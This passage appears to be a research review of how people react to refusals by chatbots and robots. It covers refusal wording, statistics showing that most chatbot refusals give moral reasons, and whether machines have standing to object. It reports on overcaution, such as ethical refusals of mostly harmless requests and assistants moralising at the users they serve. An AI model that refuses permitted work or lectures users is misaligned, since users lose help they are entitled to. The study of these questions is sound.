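If people resent a refusal because they feel reproached, a machine that states the reproach should provoke more resentment than one that just says no.

Researchers who study politeness describe the reproach in terms of "face", the public self-image that people want to protect. Jackson, Wen and Williams explain in *Tact in Noncompliance* that face has two parts. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of you and what you want, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Face threat is the damage a remark does to either. Any refusal interferes with the user's plans, but a moral refusal also expresses disapproval of them.

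### One request, four refusals

Suppose a café owner asks an assistant to post a five-star review of her own café under a customer's name. The assistant could refuse in at least four ways:

| Reason given | What the assistant might write | Where the blame falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | Unclear, so she has to guess |
| Inability | "I can't log in to the review site." | On the machine |
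| A rule | "My developer doesn't allow me to post reviews." | On the company |
| A moral objection | "That would deceive people who are choosing where to eat, so it would be wrong." | On the user |

The last column follows *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on older research into how people explain their own conduct. All four replies interfere equally with the owner's plan, but the machine tells her she was wrong to want the review only in the moral objection. Comparing that reply with the one citing a rule would come close to isolating the effect of reproach.

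A refusal without a stated reason isn't neutral, because people can supply a reason themselves. One of Tang's interviewees seems to have done this when blunt refusals made her feel ashamed.

Moral refusals also differ in how directly they blame the user. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues contrast a robot that says it would be "a bad robot" if it obeyed with one that tells the user "You're a bad person for asking me to do that!" The rebel in the burglary game was closer to the "bad robot" wording, because he explained why he wouldn't accuse anyone and never mentioned the participant who had. People disliked him anyway. So the gentler wording may do little to keep the café owner from feeling blamed, because she can infer that if posting the review would be bad, so was asking for it.

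### How chatbots word their refusals

Li and colleagues sent the same 200 harmful requests to 16 models to find out which reasons chatbots give for refusing, and had another model, GPT-5.5, classify the 3,200 replies. Two of the researchers also classified 100 of the replies by hand, and GPT-5.5's classification of the reason matched theirs for 72 of the 77 refusals in that sample.

The models refused 77% of the time. They gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals, no reason in 23%, a rule in 6%, and an inability to comply in 1%. So the wording that blames the user is by far the most common, at least for harmful requests. But models varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

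Chatbots have also largely stopped apologising. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was 0% to 4%. None of the 16 models hedged, as a person might by saying "I'm not sure I should". Instead, they offered to help with something else (55% of refusals) or provided safer information (39%).

These figures don't show how often an ordinary user gets a moral refusal, because every request in the sample was harmful. The ethical category also includes responses in which the model only points out that something is illegal.

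A kindly worded refusal can also imply a judgment of the user. When asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 apologised, refused, and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. Li and colleagues classified this as a show of concern, but point out that it treats the request as a symptom, which may offend the user as much as open criticism would. They ask whether recent training has led models to adopt "a stance of moral superiority over users". Meat-eaters expect a similar attitude from vegetarians. Li and colleagues studied only the replies, so they can't say whether users take them that way.

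### When a robot rebukes someone

The best evidence on explicit reproach comes from experiments with robots. Jackson and colleagues showed 58 people videos of a robot called Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. One student leaves the room, and the other asks Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper replies with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!").

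Each participant watched all four combinations and rated Pepper after each one. They clearly liked it less than before only when it rebuked the student for wanting a hint, and they thought this rebuke was much too harsh. Rebuking the student who was interested in the wallet had no clear effect on how much they liked Pepper. There was weak evidence that they found the pointed question too mild for the wallet request.

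An explicit reproach made the robot less likeable only when it was out of proportion to the offence, as Jackson and colleagues had predicted. This fits less well with the self-threat explanation, since a reproach you deserve should threaten your self-image more than one you can dismiss as petty. But the participants were onlookers whose own self-image was not at stake, and the student who asked about the wallet might have resented the rebuke much more than they did.

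In *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024), 31 participants recruited at an engineering university played the person making the request. Each sat at a table with a half-built circuit and a talking robot, and took the role of Riley, whose teammate Sam had gone to the restroom. Riley asked the robot for one of four things: the code Sam needed to collect his pay, a false time for the team's task, agreement that Sam was unqualified, or help with a harmless prank. The robot had four replies, and participants went through all 16 combinations of request and reply.

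Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, repeated the experiment online with 200 people, who each watched four videos instead of playing Riley. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales, with the laboratory result first and the online result second.

| The robot's reply | Harshness | Appropriateness | Likely effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt: "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 4.95, 3.83 | 5.11, 5.76 | 5.32, 5.17 |
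| Formal: an apology and a reminder that "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 2.19, 2.25 | 5.85, 6.14 | 5.00, 5.13 |
| Familiar: "Well, aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 3.27, 3.18 | 4.62, 5.24 | 4.12, 4.63 |
| Vague: "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 2.93, 3.13 | 4.62, 5.14 | 3.65, 4.05 |

Both groups found the formal reply the most appropriate, and thought it about as likely to work as the blunt one. This is consistent with people minding a refusal less when it cites a shared rule than when it condemns them. But the formal reply also includes an apology, so it's hard to know which part people liked.

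The familiar and vague replies did worse, although people often joke or hint to spare each other's feelings. The researchers suggest that participants didn't think a robot was close enough to its teammates to talk like that. Copying human tact apparently doesn't reliably make a machine's refusal more welcome.

In the laboratory, people rated the blunt reply about as appropriate as the formal one when Riley wanted Sam's pay code (5.77 against 5.87), but much less appropriate when Riley only wanted the robot to agree that Sam was unqualified (4.45 against 5.68). Similarly, in the Battleship result, people objected to a rebuke only when the request was minor. However, in the online experiment, which had over six times as many people, there was no clear sign that the best reply depended on the request.

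In the harshness column, people who played Riley rated the blunt reply more than a point harsher than people who watched the videos did, while the two groups nearly agreed about the other three replies. A reproach may sound harsher when it is aimed at you. But the groups also differed in age and background, and the students heard each reply four times, which may have sharpened the contrast. The students were acting out requests that the researchers had written, so they had little to feel guilty about. Neither experiment measured how much people liked the robot.

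The online participants also wrote what else they would want to know before judging such a robot in real life. About 20 wanted to know what data it collected or who would see it, and one asked whether it reported bad behaviour to anyone. About 15 mentioned the values and biases of its creators. Better wording wouldn't settle any of these worries, and whether a robot reports people to their supervisors may matter more than how politely it speaks.

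### Do people want to hear the moral reason?

Sometimes a machine has both a moral and a practical reason to refuse, and could avoid offending people by mentioning only the practical one. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked 97 people what they would want such a machine to say, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*. In their videos, a man or woman tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabbie, who is asleep. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, and the robot isn't very good at any of the movements.

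Each participant judged three such requests and chose the best of four refusals each time, which gave 291 choices. They chose the moral reason alone 132 times, the moral reason together with the inability 126 times, a refusal without a reason 20 times, and the inability alone 13 times. The contents of the cup and the difficulty of the movement made almost no difference to their choices.

Some participants thought mentioning the robot's clumsiness weakened the moral point. One wrote that the robot's ability to throw things "should not be the decisive factor". Others wanted the robot to give both reasons because they thought the person would then stop asking.

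This seems to contradict the votes on Chatbot Arena, where Pasch found that users punished ethical refusals more than technical ones. The results may differ because those users had made the requests themselves, whereas Hanson's participants were free to side with Gabbie. They may also differ because pouring coffee on a sleeping woman is obviously wrong, while most of the requests that drew an ethical refusal on Chatbot Arena were harmless. Telling which explanation is right would take an experiment in which a machine refuses people's own requests, some harmless and some not. Hanson's robot also said only that the act would harm Gabbie and did not criticise the person who asked.

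### Softer refusals may just be more helpful

Wester and colleagues' *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (2024) is an early study of how people react to different styles of chatbot refusal. According to Li and colleagues, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than replies that gave some information or redirected them.

Zheng and colleagues borrowed three of these styles for their experiment. Participants saw requests that could be innocent or not, such as one for classic jokes, and rated one of five kinds of reply:

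- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with an explanation;
- a refusal that points to a safer, related topic;
- "partial compliance", which gives general information about the topic but nothing the user could act on, and never actually says no;
- a full answer.

People liked the full answer most and the flat refusal least. Partial compliance did best of the other three. It scored below the full answer on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again, but by less than half as much as the flat refusal did.

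People may prefer partial compliance to a flat refusal because it leaves out the "no", or because it also gives them some of what they asked for. A user who wants jokes and gets a few remarks about what makes a joke last is a little better off than one who gets nothing. The popularity of the full answer suggests that help matters a great deal. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask whether people felt judged, so the preference doesn't show that partial compliance makes people feel less judged.

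Help probably isn't the whole explanation, because people also preferred an explained refusal to a flat one, even though it gave them no more of what they had asked for, and rated it slightly better than being pointed to another topic. Kuzmenko and Shvai found something similar when 54 people read about robots that received unsafe orders. Participants trusted a robot that refused and expressed concern about the danger almost as much as one that offered a safer alternative (6.11 and 6.20 out of 7), and far more than one that obeyed (2.84). The study didn't include a bare refusal, so we can't tell how much the expression of concern added.

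The preference for explanations doesn't show that explanations make people feel less judged. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, an explanation could also make a refusal more satisfying when the question was purely factual and gave nobody a reason to feel judged. People may simply like to know why they aren't getting an answer.

If anything, the popularity of explanations counts against the view that people dislike refusals because of the implied reproach, since explaining what is wrong with a request makes the reproach explicit. This objection would be stronger if all the explanations in Zheng's study had been moral, but the study counted any reason for refusing as an explanation.

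A fairer test of how people react to reproach would keep the help the same. Two assistants could refuse to post the café owner's fake review and then draft the same message inviting real customers to review the café. One would say that the review site forbids fake reviews, and the other that posting one would be dishonest. If she found the two drafts equally useful but liked the second assistant less, a difference in help couldn't be the reason.

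Zheng and colleagues also found that chatbots rarely used partial compliance. One likely cause is that reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, often scored partial compliance lowest of any kind of refusal. Those results come from older chatbots. The newer ones that Li and colleagues examined often provided safer information, but they usually refused the request as well, typically on ethical grounds. They may be giving users more help while still reproaching them.

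### The cost of tact

A refusal worded to protect the user's feelings can make the requested act seem more acceptable. In research that Elder describes, a robot had this effect just by asking a practical question. Briggs and colleagues cite what they call preliminary evidence that asking for clarification can similarly influence both the person who gave the order and any bystanders. They recommend that robots refuse clearly.

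Jackson and colleagues looked for this effect in the Battleship experiment and didn't find it. Participants' views of how wrong the request was, and whether it would be permissible for Pepper to comply, depended on the request and not on Pepper's reply. The researchers suggest this is because neither reply implied that Pepper might comply. If they are right, the problem is sounding willing to comply, not being polite. An assistant would sound ready to help if it asked the café owner "Which customer's name should I use?", whereas "Are you sure you should be posting that?" is an objection.

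That experiment is a weak test because each participant judged the same request twice, once after the question and once after the rebuke, and may have repeated the first answer. The experiment also included no reply that only asked for clarification, so it couldn't compare the two kinds of question directly.

A more obvious problem with vague refusals is that they can confuse people. One participant in the online version of the Riley experiment complained about the robot's evasive replies: "How is the team member supposed to know whether that's a yes or no?" A machine can also mislead people by saying it is unable to comply. As Hanson and colleagues point out, a robot that mentions only its weak arms may imply that it would obey if it were stronger. If the café owner hears that the assistant can't log in, she may ask it to write the review for her to post.

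Partial compliance raises the same worry, since the chatbot never tells users that anything was wrong with the request. Zheng and colleagues found that people's views of what the chatbot should have done tended to follow what it did, even after accounting for the motive they had been asked to imagine. The researchers believe that a chatbot's behaviour shapes its users' ethical judgments, but people may also have called a reply appropriate because they liked it.

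A machine may be able to discourage people without criticising them. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a small robot to knock over towers of soda cans, including a red one they had just watched it finish building. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, and acted increasingly distressed if they insisted. It gave in after three repeated requests, but between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before then. The protests were closer to pleas than rebukes, and they worked about as well when the robot didn't look human or communicated only by text. But knocking over cans is hardly immoral, and the people who gave up may have felt sorry for the robot or grown tired of arguing with it.

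## Do people think a machine has the right to tell them no?

The café owner may agree that fake reviews are dishonest and still be annoyed to hear it from software she pays for. Her complaint would then be about standing, the recognised right to object to or blame someone else's conduct. People often challenge each other's standing. For example, a teenager might tell her father, who smokes, that he can't lecture anyone about cigarettes, without denying that they are harmful.

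### What gives someone the right to object

Philosophers have proposed at least four conditions for standing to blame someone. The blamer mustn't be a hypocrite, mustn't have taken part in the wrongdoing, must have good grounds for thinking the other person is at fault, and must have some business getting involved. The accountant who won't sign false figures meets all four, because she hasn't signed anything, she has read the figures, and her boss wants her signature.

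An AI assistant has a weaker case. If it wrote a fake review for the café owner last week, as an inconsistent chatbot might have done, she could call it a hypocrite. It may also lack good grounds for objecting, since it knows only what she typed, and the customer may have dictated the review over the counter and asked her to post it. Whether the review is the assistant's business depends on whether the assistant is only a tool, in which case posting the review is entirely the owner's act. If the assistant would itself be doing something wrong, it has a reason to decline, as the accountant does.

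*Why does possessing standing to blame matter* defends the view that standing doesn't matter for its own sake, and that people should care about it because arguing over it helps them understand the alleged wrong. On this view, the owner who asks what a chatbot could know about her customers may not be dodging the issue, because the answer could show that the review isn't fake.

Whether a refusal seems out of line also depends on the refuser's role. If a friend won't order steak because he thinks eating meat is wrong, you may find him tiresome, but you would accept that he can choose his own dinner. You will probably think a waiter has overstepped if he won't bring you a steak for the same reason. The rebel in the burglary game was in the friend's position, and an assistant is usually in the waiter's. So machines should seem to overstep more often than the human rebels psychologists have studied,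 although a human subordinate could seem to as well.

People who think a machine has no right to tell them no may shrug off its objection, because it means nothing to them coming from a machine. Or they may be angrier than they would be with a person, because something meant to serve them is telling them what to do.

### Who should make a moral decision

In nine studies published in 2018, Bigman and Gray asked people in the United States and Canada whether machines should make life-changing decisions. Their measure is close to standing, because participants rated who should decide rather than which decision was right. For instance, participants rated how much they agreed that it was appropriate for a computer to decide, or that it should be forbidden from deciding. On the scale of 1 to 5, higher scores mean that participants found the decider more acceptable.

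| Decision | What happened | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to risk surgery on a child with a spinal injury | The child died | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Whether to risk surgery on a child with a spinal injury | The child recovered | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Whether to fire a missile at a suspected terrorist | It missed him and killed four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

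Participants objected to the machine even when the operation succeeded, so they weren't only afraid of bad results. They thought machines were less able to think than people and much less able to feel. In most of the studies, both beliefs statistically accounted for part of the objection. Participants applied the same standard to humans, finding it less acceptable for a colonel to decide on a missile strike when the researchers described him as having little capacity to think or little capacity to feel.

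Bigman and Gray tried three ways of reducing the objection. First, they limited the machine to giving advice. Of 100 people choosing who should decide about the child's surgery, 64 wanted a doctor advised by a computer, 32 wanted the doctor alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide.

Next, they gave the computer an expressive voice and had it claim to feel emotions. Participants thought it had slightly more feeling but didn't find it significantly more acceptable as a decision-maker (2.43, compared with 2.29 for a flat-voiced version).

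The third attempt, making the machine more expert, worked only when people could compare it directly with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer, and 72% chose it when its rate rose to 95%. But when separate groups each rated only one decider, the higher success rate made no significant difference.

People seem willing to let a machine give its opinion on moral matters but not make the final decision. A refusal may only express the machine's opinion, or it may settle the matter. The café owner can ignore the assistant's opinion and post the review herself, but the care-robot owner who can't fetch her own drink has to go without. If people object to machines making the final decision, they should object more to refusals they can't get around.

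The participants were onlookers, and Bigman and Gray say the objection could be weaker or stronger in people with a personal stake. They also didn't test decisions without a moral side, so people may dislike machines making any important decision, not just moral ones. In every story with a known outcome, the machine went ahead with the surgery or the strike, so nobody rated a machine that held back.

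This may explain why the results seem to conflict with those of the nursing experiments, in which the robot lost approval only when it used force. Those researchers also asked about the decision itself. Someone could think that a robot has no right to overrule a doctor and still be glad that it left the patient alone.

### Shrugging off a machine's moral advice

*Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors are less likely to be followed* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) compared human and AI supervisors in six experiments with nearly 1,500 people. In one, participants imagined receiving a bonus of 10,000 yuan while a member of their team was in financial trouble. They said how much they would give this person, heard their supervisor recommend 5,600 yuan, and then named a final amount. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 1.02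 with a human supervisor and 0.67 with an AI.

People who had the AI supervisor were also slightly less worried about being judged. They agreed less strongly, for example, that the supervisor would look down on them if they did badly. Being less worried accounted for a small part of the difference in how closely they followed the advice.

In a later experiment, some participants learned that their supervisor would evaluate everything they did, including how much they gave to earthquake relief. They followed a human's advice more than an AI's (0.72 versus 0.50). Among participants who learned that the supervisor would evaluate only their job performance, the difference was not significant. This is good evidence that people can dismiss a machine's moral advice because they care less about how it evaluates them. But all the decisions were imaginary, and the supervisors recommended good deeds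 without criticising anyone.

Distrust may also make a machine's objection easier to dismiss. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies in which Simon Myers and Jim Everett tested 2,604 people. Participants trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human.

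Part of the distrust was about a particular kind of reasoning. People had less trust in advisors who recommended harming some people for the greater good, or putting many strangers ahead of family, and they expected AI to give such advice more often. An assistant that refuses to deceive a café's customers isn't reasoning that way, so people might distrust its refusal less than these results imply.

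People also told researchers directly that they doubted machines' moral authority. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants advised by a robot weighed the same moral considerations as those advised by a human, but they often questioned whether the robot understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some expressed these doubts even when they agreed with the robot's advice. The café owner could accept that her review is dishonest without accepting that the assistant has any right to say so.

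She might also think the machine has misjudged her. *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2022) studied reactions to AI that would rate people's moral character from their behaviour. In a representative British sample of 446 people, 40% found this unacceptable and 26% found it acceptable.

The researchers then had Americans answer questions about their moral views, sorted them into 16 moral profiles, and asked them to guess how common their own profile was. In one group of 495, 88% thought it was rarer than it was, and paying another group for accurate guesses didn't remove the error. In a further study, people expected AI to do worse with unusual profiles, and those who believed this more strongly expected it to do worse with their own.

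People who hold these beliefs can answer a machine's criticism by saying that it doesn't understand their case. But Purcell and Bonnefon asked only about AI, and people might say the same to a human stranger. An assistant that refuses one request is also judging much less than a person's whole character.

Other findings suggest that people don't automatically reject a machine's moral views. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers to ethical dilemmas with those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. The 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, rated the two sets of advice about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's when they had to choose. GPT-4 is now an old model, so poor advice is unlikely to be the main obstacle to people accepting a machine's moral views.

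*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* reports two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. In the first, participants read a manager's verdict on the refusal. They were somewhat less willing to accept a negative verdict than a positive one, but whether the manager was human or an AI made no significant difference. In the second, participants compared opposing verdicts from a human and an AI. They favoured the AI when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it, but favoured neither when the AI condemned it and the human approved. If people thought a machine had no right to condemn anyone, they should have sided with the human in the latter case.

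### Getting angry at a tool that oversteps

There is less evidence for the angrier reaction. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues on philosophical grounds that people feel dehumanised when a machine takes over work that seems to need something uniquely human. A judge who sentences someone unfairly may feel guilty, but a program has no conscience and no understanding of fairness. The people who run the program can also escape guilt by leaving the moral burden to it.

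That argument is about machines that sentence criminals, hire staff and approve loans, which have far more power over people than an assistant that won't write a review. But a moral refusal could offend for a similar reason, because the assistant seems to act on a conscience that the user thinks it doesn't have. The user may also suspect that the company is using software to lecture customers so that no employee has to defend the lecture.

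The care-robot poll is more direct evidence. People expected more obedience from a robot if the patient owned it, though the poll didn't measure anger. The man who was furious when ChatGPT refused him doesn't fit this explanation well, because he saw ChatGPT as a friend rather than a tool.

One of Xu's experiments offers slight evidence against the angrier reaction. Participants followed advice about walking for charity less when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. This difference was still statistically significant, though only just, after controlling for participants' negative emotions, so anger at the AI probably doesn't explain all of it. But the email giving the advice told participants they were free to choose, which a refusal doesn't do.

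### Enforcing a rule that somebody else made

People may accept a machine's "no" more readily if the machine is applying a rule it didn't make. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, had people read about companies that put either an AI or a human executive in charge of checking that the company followed ethical standards. In the first experiment, which had 259 participants, people were slightly more willing to buy shoes from the company that used the AI (4.88 out of 7, compared with 4.53).

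In another study, 299 people rated a bank more favourably when an AI did the checking (5.24, compared with 4.21). They also suspected the AI less of having ulterior motives, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in ratings. This isn't surprising, because they had read that the bank's executives earned more when profits rose.

A direct test of whether the AI's advantage came from seeming to have no ulterior motives was inconclusive. The researchers told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit before ethics. This should have removed the advantage if the explanation was right, but the advantage stayed about the same. However, participants still suspected the AI less than the executive, so the explanation could still be right.

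In the experiment that compared enforcing moral rules with making moral decisions, 35% of the people who considered the enforcing role mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, and 33% said moral matters need a human. Among those who considered the deciding role, 18% mentioned the lack of ulterior motives and 52% said a human was needed. People accepted AI more as an enforcer, but its average rating in that role was still just below the neutral midpoint, so they did not prefer it to a human.

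Nyilasy and colleagues give chatbot refusals as an everyday example of AI enforcing rules, but a user might see a refusal differently. The participants in these studies were shoppers, and the AI was keeping a company honest on their behalf. The café owner is in the company's position, and people often like strict inspectors less once they have to deal with one.

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people obey a machine's rule when obeying costs them money. The 977 American participants watched 20 coins disappear from a screen, one per second. They could press a button at any time and keep ten cents for each coin left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody. Half the participants learned that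 ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half learned that another user of the survey website had.

Participants obeyed the rule at almost the same rate whether it came from ChatGPT (64.3%) or the other user (63.9%). Suri and colleagues could rule out a difference larger than 6.7 percentage points. Participants also trusted the two about equally, even though they felt less close to ChatGPT (3.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 5.7 for the other user).

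This is still compatible with Xu's finding that people follow a human's moral advice more than an AI's, if a human has more influence mainly when people worry about what that human will think. In Xu's earthquake experiment, the difference appeared only when the supervisor would evaluate the donation, and nobody was evaluating the people who watched the coins.

The experiment doesn't establish that people grant a machine as much authority as a person, because the human who set the rule was a stranger with no authority either. People in similar experiments obey at about the same rate whoever sets the rule. They may respect rules in general, or assume that the researchers want them to wait. Suri and colleagues warn that people may care more about who sets a rule when the rule has moral consequences.

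### A known rule or the machine's own judgment

Nobody has tested whether people think a machine has more right to refuse when it cites a rule than when it gives its own moral judgment. Most of the relevant studies concern advice or authority, so the answer has to be inferred.

If the assistant tells the café owner that the review site bans reviews written by the business itself, it needs little authority of its own, because it is citing rules she accepted when she opened her account. She may think the rule is silly, but she would have to take that up with the site. If the assistant instead says it considers the review dishonest and won't help with it, it is making a moral decision, and people are less willing to accept AI in that role. She can object that it doesn't understand honesty, doesn't know her situation, or is there to do what she asks.

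The refusal that cites a rule should therefore provoke less anger about overstepping. But the comparison of differently worded refusals suggested that it also implies less criticism of her, so a milder reaction could be due to either.

Her reaction to the moral refusal is harder to predict, because the same objections could lead her to laugh it off or lose her temper. Users may differ in which they do. If most didn't care and a few were furious, the average rating could show only mild dislike, so researchers would need to look at how the ratings were spread.

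A refusal is also harder to ignore than advice. Xu's participants could ignore the AI supervisor and keep their bonus, and Suri's could break the rule by pressing a button. The café owner can dismiss the assistant's reasons, but her review still isn't posted. She may not care about its objection if she can post the review herself in two minutes, but if she relies on the assistant for all her online business, the refusal is harder to ignore and she is more likely to feel that the assistant has overstepped. The studies of advice and rules therefore probably overstate how easily people would dismiss a refusal.

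Citing a rule might not help much if the user has never heard of it or doubts that it applies. She never agreed to the policy written by the assistant's developer, and it may look to her like the company's own moral opinion. The assistant also has to interpret rules. If a customer really did dictate the review, the assistant has to decide whether the site's ban covers it, and the user may dispute that decision as she would any other judgment.

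Unlike resentment towards a moral rebel, anger about overstepping doesn't require a guilty conscience. If the review were genuine and the assistant refused anyway, the café owner would have nothing to be ashamed of but even more reason to think the assistant had no right to refuse.

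## Would people resent a machine more if it seemed more human?

Suppose the café owner's assistant had a name, a face and a friendly voice, and told her it didn't feel right about posting her fake review. These human touches could make the refusal easier or harder to accept, depending on what they lead her to believe about the machine.

| If humanlike features make the machine seem | Resentment should | Because |
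|---|---|---|
| More able to disapprove | Rise | She can imagine it thinking badly of her |
| More comparable to her | Rise | Its good conduct becomes a standard she has failed to meet |
| Warmer | Fall | She is readier to assume it means well |
| More entitled to an opinion | Fall | People accept objections from a colleague that they wouldn't accept from a tool |

These effects could all happen at once, so if an experiment found no difference between a humanlike machine that refuses and a plain one, opposite effects might have cancelled out.

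### What counts as humanlike

Researchers use the word "anthropomorphism" for at least four things. A robot may look human, for example by having a face or two legs. A chatbot may talk like a person, making jokes and calling itself "I". People may also think a machine has feelings, or that it has moral agency, meaning that it can tell right from wrong and act accordingly.

The owner can anticipate reproach from the assistant only if she sees it as a moral agent that can judge her conduct. Believing that it has feelings would make the reproach more personal but isn't essential. To feel outdone by the assistant, she would also have to believe that it had a choice, and probably that it gave something up by refusing. A face or a chatty manner would add to her resentment only if it encouraged beliefs like these.

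People can attribute feelings to a machine without attributing much more moral agency to it. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared people who use ChatGPT with people who use Replika, an AI companion app. Replika users rated their chatbot's sentience, or capacity to feel, 1.09 standard deviations higher than ChatGPT users rated theirs. The difference for moral agency was only 0.24 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. People choose which app they use, so Replika may not have caused the difference in sentience ratings.

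In other settings these judgments are harder to separate. Banks, in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, reports that people who first encounter a humanoid robot tend to form impressions of its mind, morality and trustworthiness together, though the evidence is mixed. People may also take intelligence as a sign of morality, an inference that *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* examines in nine studies with 3,895 participants. If they do, an intelligent assistant that communicates in plain text could seem more capable of disapproval than a less intelligent one with a face.

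Having the machine talk about its feelings probably wouldn't change much. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that people tend to treat an AI's claim to be sentient as pretence, and people saw only slightly more feeling in Bigman and Gray's emotional computer. The café owner may likewise hear "I don't feel right about this" as a line somebody at the company wrote.

### Why angry customers punish a humanlike chatbot

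The clearest evidence that a humanlike chatbot can provoke more hostility comes from a study of customer service, not morality. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine that a camera they had bought for a trip arrived broken. Some read a version designed to make them angry, in which the delivery was late and customer service had passed them from one person to another. Everyone then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and referred to itself as "I". Both chatbots left it unclear whether the problem would be solved.

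Among the 197 people in the analysis, angry customers gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the automated centre 2.58. Customers who read the calmer version rated Jamie slightly higher than the automated centre, but not significantly. In a parallel experiment with a sad story, people preferred Jamie (2.53, compared with 1.90), so a humanlike chatbot doesn't put off everyone who is upset.

Crolic and colleagues think disappointed expectations explain this. A name and a face lead people to expect a chatbot to take action and sort things out. In another experiment, people rated these expectations at 5.50 out of 7 for Jamie and 4.94 for the automated centre. After the chat they rated the two about equally (3.88 and 4.09), so Jamie had fallen further short. Calm customers were disappointed too, but only angry ones were less willing to buy the company's camera after talking to Jamie.

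If this explanation is right, the penalty should vanish when the chatbot meets people's expectations, and it did. When the chatbot answered every question, angry customers rated the company about the same whichever version they had used. When it left some unanswered, they rated the company 5.06 with the automated centre, 4.69 with a faceless Jamie, and 4.28 with a Jamie that had a face.

Lowering expectations in advance also worked. Angry customers who were warned that the chatbot was "just a bot" and that they shouldn't get their hopes too high rated the company about equally with either chatbot. Those who got no warning rated it 3.90 with Jamie and 4.63 with the automated centre. This is better evidence for the role of expectations than the researchers' statistical test of whether they accounted for the lower willingness to buy. In that test, the result for angry customers was barely significant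 and not reliably different from the result for calm ones. But the words "just a bot" may also have made Jamie seem less like a person who could be at fault.

Being disappointed by a machine is different from feeling morally threatened by it. The customers had done nothing wrong, and Jamie didn't disapprove of them. They were annoyed because something that seemed like a person gave them no more help than a form would. The café owner might be angrier at her assistant's refusal for the same reason if it were called Jamie, but then she should be just as angry if it failed because it couldn't log in. Her anger would point to reproach only if it were greater after the moral refusal than after the login failure. A notice that the assistant turns down dishonest requests should prevent disappointment, but she could still feel judged when it turned hers down.

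Crolic and colleagues also analysed 34,639 real conversations that customers of a phone company had rated. The company's chatbot had a woman's name and a cartoon face. Customers who wrote angrily were less satisfied if they used its name, but using the name made no clear difference among customers who showed no anger. The result was only just statistically significant. It is also hard to interpret, because customers may type the name out of friendliness or, when irritated, for emphasis.

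The Jamie experiments changed several humanlike qualities at once. In a separate check, another group rated Jamie higher than the automated centre on a set of questions about whether it seemed like a person and had a mind of its own, free will and consciousness. None of the questions was about whether it could tell right from wrong. The main ratings concerned service and the company, so they don't show whether anyone disliked Jamie itself.

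A humanlike machine that refuses could also make users feel more bossed around. Crolic and colleagues cite research in which players enjoyed a computer game less when its helper was humanlike, because the helper undermined their sense of acting on their own. That effect would add to a user's feeling of losing control, even if the helper never criticised her.

### People like humanlike agents but don't defer to them

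If people excuse a machine because they like it, they should resent a warmer one less. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Sidney Scott-Sharoni* (2025) outlines four experiments from her doctorate that compared how much people liked an AI with how they treated it. Participants interacted with a voice agent that was either humanlike or robotic.

In a trivia quiz, participants could change their answers after learning an agent's answers. The more humanlike they found the agent, the more they liked it and the less they changed their answers to match its answers. In another experiment, participants judged moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, an example from Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025). They again preferred the humanlike agent but followed the robotic one more, whether or not the agent's judgment was moral.

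This seems to count against the idea that a more humanlike machine seems more entitled to an opinion. If it does seem more entitled, that didn't make people defer to it. Scott-Sharoni suspects the cause is automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. A robotic voice may sound as if it is reporting a calculation, while a humanlike one sounds as if it is giving an opinion, which you can weigh against your own. If so, the owner might find it easier to dismiss a moral objection from a humanlike assistant, yet also take it more personally.

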